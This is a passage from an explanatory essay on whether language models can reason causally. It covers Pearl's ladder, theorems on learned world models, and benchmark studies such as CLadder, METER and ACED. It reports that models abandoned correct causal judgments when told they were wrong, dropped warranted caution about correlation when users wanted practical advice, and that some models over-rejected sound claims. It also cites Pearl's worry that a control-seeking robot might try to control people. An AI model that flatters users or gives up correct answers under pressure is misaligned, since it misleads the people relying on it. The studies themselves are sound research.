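where P is the true probability, n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for one that can handle 501.

This second theorem assumes a finite environment whose laws stay fixed and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the complete state, which rules out hidden factors like the patients' resistance in the hospital. The result fails for agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that give no useful limits on the probabilities.

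Both papers agree with Pearl that broad competence requires a model of the world. Unlike Pearl, they hold that a learning system may acquire such a model without anyone building it in. "Acquire" has a weak sense here. The theorems show that the agent's choices contain the same information as the model, but an engineer might still find nothing resembling a diagram inside the network.

The theorems do not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt to every change. Their result also covers only the rungs up to intervention, so an agent could pass all their tests without knowing whether a treatment has no effect on anyone or saves half the patients and kills the other half.

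### Parrots, people and babies

Zečević and colleagues accept that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly but deny that this makes them causal. They conjecture that the models recite causal facts from their training text. In their view, inferring from measurements that altitude affects temperature gives a person an understanding that merely reading it does not. They took their own tests as evidence that the models of the time were poor even at reciting causal facts.

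Tiehen's version of the worry concerns Pearl's mini-Turing test, in which a machine hears a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old would. Tiehen expects language models to pass eventually, and thinks this would expose a fault in the test. A model could pass without grasping interventions or counterfactuals, because it relies entirely on what people who can act and imagine have learned and written down. He calls this a "mini-Lovelace" reply, after Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything.

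But people also get most of their causal knowledge from others. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has run a study, and we don't usually say they are only reciting. Pearl made the comparison himself in 2023, when he told Mackenzie that ChatGPT's situation resembled learning from teachers who had never experimented and had themselves learned from books. He thought people were different because they are born with "an innate causal model or an innate template," which they update as they learn.

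This answer shifts the dispute from where a learner gets its causal facts to what the learner does with them. It may be right about people, but the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't support it as an argument against machines. The theorem implies that causal assumptions need a source, but doesn't determine whether that source is evolution, a programmer or training.

Pearl still has doubts about language models. In January 2026 he discussed why they will not lead to artificial general intelligence with Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. Later that year he told The Peterman Post that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder," because they take in "world models authored by you and me" rather than raw data. This is more accurate than his 2023 statement that the restrictions no longer hold, because the restrictions still apply and language models satisfy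 them by drawing on information from the higher rungs.

Pearl now proposes a different test, in which a system receives raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, chooses some experiments, and must work as a scientist without articles from the Internet. He believes today's language models could not do this. A baby, by contrast, plays with toys and learns which ones make a noise, driven by an inborn wish to control its surroundings.

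The test is hard for people too. Scientists rarely work without reading other scientists, and Pearl said in the same interview that a language model given only raw data would have the same difficulty as a human. His interviewer, Ryan Peterman, then asked about a robot that plays with toys at random and passes the results to a language model. Pearl didn't deny that it would make discoveries, but warned that a robot with a baby's craving for control might try to control us. When asked whether a fleet of experimenting robots could supply some of what was missing, he said "Sure." He also sees no obstacle to reaching general intelligence by combining language models with methods for reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals. He therefore still objects to language models that learn only from text, but no longer to learning machines in general.

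Pearl used to argue that a machine could not fake causal understanding, because the number of possible questions grows so quickly with the number of variables that no memory could store all the answers. He told The Peterman Post that language models get around this because they "steal from the Internet." But the Internet is also finite and can't contain an answer for every story someone might invent. If language models only repeat text from the Internet, they should fail on new stories.

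## How well do language models answer causal questions?

New stories are easy to write, but a model can use any of several abilities to answer a question about one correctly. In the hospital example, it might remember a published trial of the drug, calculate the survival rates of 0.25 and 0.40 from the causal diagram and the records, notice that the records alone don't show that the drug works, or propose a trial and learn from the result. Tests often fail to distinguish these abilities, and language models are much better at some than at others.

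### Recalling known causal facts

Much of the early optimism came from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), in which Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which affects the other. It chose correctly for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. It also scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about short counterfactual stories, a gain of 20 points.

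The earlier methods for cause-effect pairs worked from measurements, but GPT-4 was given only the variables' names, so it must have relied on what it had learned in training. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could reproduce part of the data set from memory. Success through recall is expected if the "causal parrots" argument is right. Such recall is still useful, because a model that gets most of the arrows right can help an analyst draw a causal diagram.

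The counterfactual stories depend on background knowledge too. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced every noun in such stories with a placeholder like X₁, and the average score of nine large open-weight models fell from 92% to 62%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because nobody can predict a fire when X₁ falls on X₂ without knowing that X₁ is a lit match and X₂ is a haystack.

Causal estimates also depend on knowing frequencies. The hospital's adjustment formula weights patients by whether they have hypertension, which 23.75% of them do. An analyst with the right diagram and survival rates who believed that half the patients had hypertension would calculate a survival rate of about 0.51 with the drug and 0.50 without it. The drug would look harmless, although it actually lowers survival from 0.40 to 0.25.

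In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can give such frequencies accurately. They took ten large data sets about the US population and asked, for example, how likely a 16-year-old is to have used marijuana. A score of 0 meant no better than a trivial guess, such as giving every answer the same probability, and 100 meant statistically indistinguishable from the data. The best open-weight models scored 41 when the question gave one characteristic of the person and 33 when it gave two to five. The only closed models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are now old. They beat the open models on a subset of the harder questions, but no model scored much above 46 there, the score for giving the national average every time.

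Plečko and colleagues conclude from the causal hierarchy theorem that the models' limited knowledge of the first rung must also limit their knowledge of interventions and counterfactuals. But their formal result is only that a model with the wrong frequencies isn't guaranteed to get interventions right. Someone who has read the report of a drug trial, for example, knows the drug's average effect without knowing how common hypertension is. An analyst can also give a model the relevant data instead of relying on its memory.

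### Calculating from a diagram and numbers

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *CLadder*, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across the three rungs, to test calculation rather than recall. A program picks a causal diagram, a story and some probabilities, then writes the question and computes the correct answer. Some of the stories are absurd or use made-up words, so that common sense won't help. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 52%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the calculation step by step helped mostly on the bottom rung. With that prompt, GPT-4 scored 83.4% on association and 67.5% on intervention, according to figures reproduced in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026).

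One of the odder questions is whether having a sister will increase a patient's chance of low cholesterol. A doctor has assigned a drug to some of the patients. Of those not assigned the drug, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Of those assigned it, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister.

In the diagram, the assignment affects whether a patient has a sister, having a sister affects cholesterol, and a hidden factor affects both of these. The hidden factor rules out a direct comparison of patients with and without sisters. But the assignment affects cholesterol only through sisters, so we can use it as what statisticians call an instrument. It raises the share of patients with low cholesterol by 5 points while lowering the share with a sister by 40 points. If a sister has the same effect on everybody, that effect is

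(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125.

Having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol by 12.5 points, so the answer is no.

A model could also answer "no" because sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it calculated the effect. We could test this by swapping the 48% and the 8%, which changes the effect to +0.125 and the correct answer to "yes" but leaves the story just as implausible. A model that calculates would then change its answer, unlike one that relies on common sense.

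Yu and Zhou tried to separate the two by replacing the meaningful variable names in 1,500 CLadder questions with placeholders while keeping the numbers the same. On intervention questions, the average accuracy of five open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters fell 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine larger open-weight models lost 6.7 points. On the sister question, one of the small models switched from a confident "no" to a "yes" with barely more than 50% confidence.

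These losses show that the models got some of their accuracy from the words, but not that the models can't calculate. Yu and Zhou scored a single "yes" or "no" with no written reasoning, which gives a model little chance to work out a ratio. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, lost only 3.2 points, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

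The renaming also garbled some questions. One gave the probability of a ringing alarm for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asked whether "X₂ coffee" would increase the chance of "ringing X₁." A reader has to guess that X₂ means drinking. The five smaller models did no worse on association questions after the renaming, but they had scored only 51% on those with the real names, about what guessing would score.

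Passing a renaming test wouldn't prove much either. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that many CLadder questions have a shortcut that still works however the names are changed. When a question asks whether doing something will raise the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two percentages almost always gives the right answer, though it fails on the sister question. A random forest, a simple statistical method that doesn't model causation, reached 87% after training on superficial features of the questions.

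Language models that reason before answering now regularly score above 90% on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and deleted the causal diagram and background, which should be necessary to calculate the answers. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that CLadder questions were in the models' training data and the models learned the patterns. They also report that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test of similar design.

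Nobody outside the companies can check what was in the training data, and the deletion result has a more charitable explanation, which is that the percentages in a question often reveal the diagram. An analyst who saw the four figures in the sister question might well guess that the assignment was an instrument. But a score of 90% is weak evidence of causal reasoning if a random forest can get 87%.

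Experiments that control the training data give better evidence that networks can learn the calculation. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks of the type used in language models on sequences of numbers, where y equals some multiple of x plus random noise. Suppose the multiple is 2, and one case has x = 3 and y = 7. The noise in that case must be 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. The networks had to follow the same procedure as for any counterfactual, in a very simple setting. They had to estimate the multiple from examples, work out the noise in one case, and carry it over to the imagined case. They learned to do this accurately on sequences they had not seen.

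In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used a similar idea to train language models. A language model writes a structural causal model as a computer program, one variable at a time. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about the causal model. Training on programs whose variables had meaningless names improved answers to medical questions that the language model had not seen. Trained models also beat larger models from the same family that had not had this training.

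People ask most causal questions in prose, without a diagram or probabilities. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. GPT-5 scored 93% when asked to find a cause described in the passage, 82% when asked what a new action would lead to, and 72% when asked what would have happened otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same. These questions don't fully match the rungs of the ladder, because the first kind mostly tests reading comprehension and has little to do with association. Human annotators had marked the answers to that kind in existing data sets, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers to the other two kinds and people checked them. Part of the decline may therefore come from how the researchers made the questions.

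### Judging whether the evidence is good enough

CLadder supplies everything needed for an answer. An official looking at the hospital's records has to notice that something is missing.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tests five models, the newest of which is GPT-5.2, on CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases. Some cases contain a sound causal claim and others a hidden flaw, such as a confounder. All five models rejected at least 96% of the unsound claims in the association cases, but some also rejected many sound ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the sound claims, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted them all.

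Chang then told the models that their judgments about interventions were probably wrong and that they should think again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had judged 97% of the cases correctly, but it abandoned three quarters of its correct answers and ended at 27%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 88% to 84%. Chang's counterfactual results for GPT-5.2 are hard to use. He reports that it correctly rejected 20% of the invalid claims and that it answered "conditional" 92% of the time. If both percentages are out of 100 cases, as they appear to be, they can't both be right.

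Stronger models can still drop their caution when a user wants advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not establish that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92–100% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7–18% when it asked for practical advice. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one, they did so in 1 response in 200.

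Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, and they became cautious again in 71–100% of cases. He takes this to mean that the models have the ability but don't express it. The results from the academic condition support this. The recovery is weaker evidence, because the follow-up hints at the problem. Caution was also the right response in all six scenarios, so a model could have reached it just by backing down, and Chang's results suggest that some models back down when challenged whether or not they were right. Either way, the official who asks which drug to order may never learn that the question can't be answered from the records.

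*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tested whether training on more interventional data fixes such errors, using small networks of 25.7 million parameters in artificial worlds. In each test world, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. The network saw a few records and had to predict Y for different settings of X. Increasing the share of interventional examples in training from none to all did not steadily improve how often the network got the direction of the effect right.

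The networks in this comparison had only observational records of the test world, so the result doesn't by itself show that networks can't answer second-rung questions. As in the hospital example, such records can't settle the direction of the effect when there is a hidden confounder, and training on other worlds can't provide the missing information about this one.

Xun's more troubling result concerns networks that did have the fact. The networks below were all trained only on interventional examples, but were given different records.

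| Records shown to the network | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 of 50 worlds | 14 | 29 |
| Half observational, half experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

When given both observational and experimental records, the network often based its answers on the correlation rather than the experiments. When Xun removed the observational records at test time, without retraining, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. A network with 0.93 billion parameters, still far smaller than any leading model, made similar errors. Whether large language models make this mistake is an open question.

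### Choosing experiments

Pearl proposed testing whether a system can learn about the world by experimenting. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and language models the same small version of this task. The player has four objects and can test any combination of them on a machine as often as they like. The machine switches on either when any one of the special objects is on it (the OR rule) or only when all of them are (the AND rule). The player has to identify the special objects and the rule.

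The AND rule is harder to discover. If A and B together switch the machine on, the cause might be A alone, B alone, or the combination, and ruling out the simpler explanations takes more tests.

| | Solved, AND rule | Solved, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
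| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded under the AND rule, it used about as many tests as successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models remain below the "top" humans on this rule, but they define top humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The top humans did need fewer tests, averaging 8.5 compared with GPT-5's 10.4.

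Adults who ran their own tests also did better under the AND rule, identifying the objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who only watched another person's tests.

ARC-AGI-3 offers broader evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. Players are given small games without instructions and have to find out what the controls do and how to win. Frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize, the organization behind it, had verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Players see what each move does, so the test doesn't measure whether they can infer causes from noisy records, where they would have to separate an effect from a hidden confounder.

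*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) adds those difficulties. In the harder part of the benchmark, ACED-Repair, the output of a greenhouse, data centre or similar system has dropped. The model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair, with about 25 controls to choose from. The names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns causal roles at random, so remembered facts are little use. A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best repair's benefit.

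GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model in the ARC result, found a working repair in 53% of the systems and also explained the cause correctly in 43%. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% of the systems, Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%. A short script repaired 51%, although it was poor at explaining the cause. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, which is first-rung information, and then tests them in experiments, which belong to the second rung. The best language model was therefore barely ahead of this script at finding repairs.

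The models did far better when they were given the question to answer. In another part of the benchmark, they could request data to answer a specified question, such as whether one variable affects another, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98% right. In the repair task, both GPT-6 models found a control that mattered and moved it in the right direction in about 90% of cases. But they tried a complete working repair in only about half of cases. In the rest, they had typically missed a second control or the right dose.

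No language model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. The language models did equally badly when a treatment helped one group and harmed another, even though a measurable marker distinguished the groups, unlike in the opposite-effects model of the coins.

Chen and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their records whether a failure came from causal reasoning, statistics or search. Some of the failures came from losing track of earlier results. The standard setup shows a model only its latest result and its own notes. When they gave GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, its success rate on the stricter measure rose from 41% to 56%.
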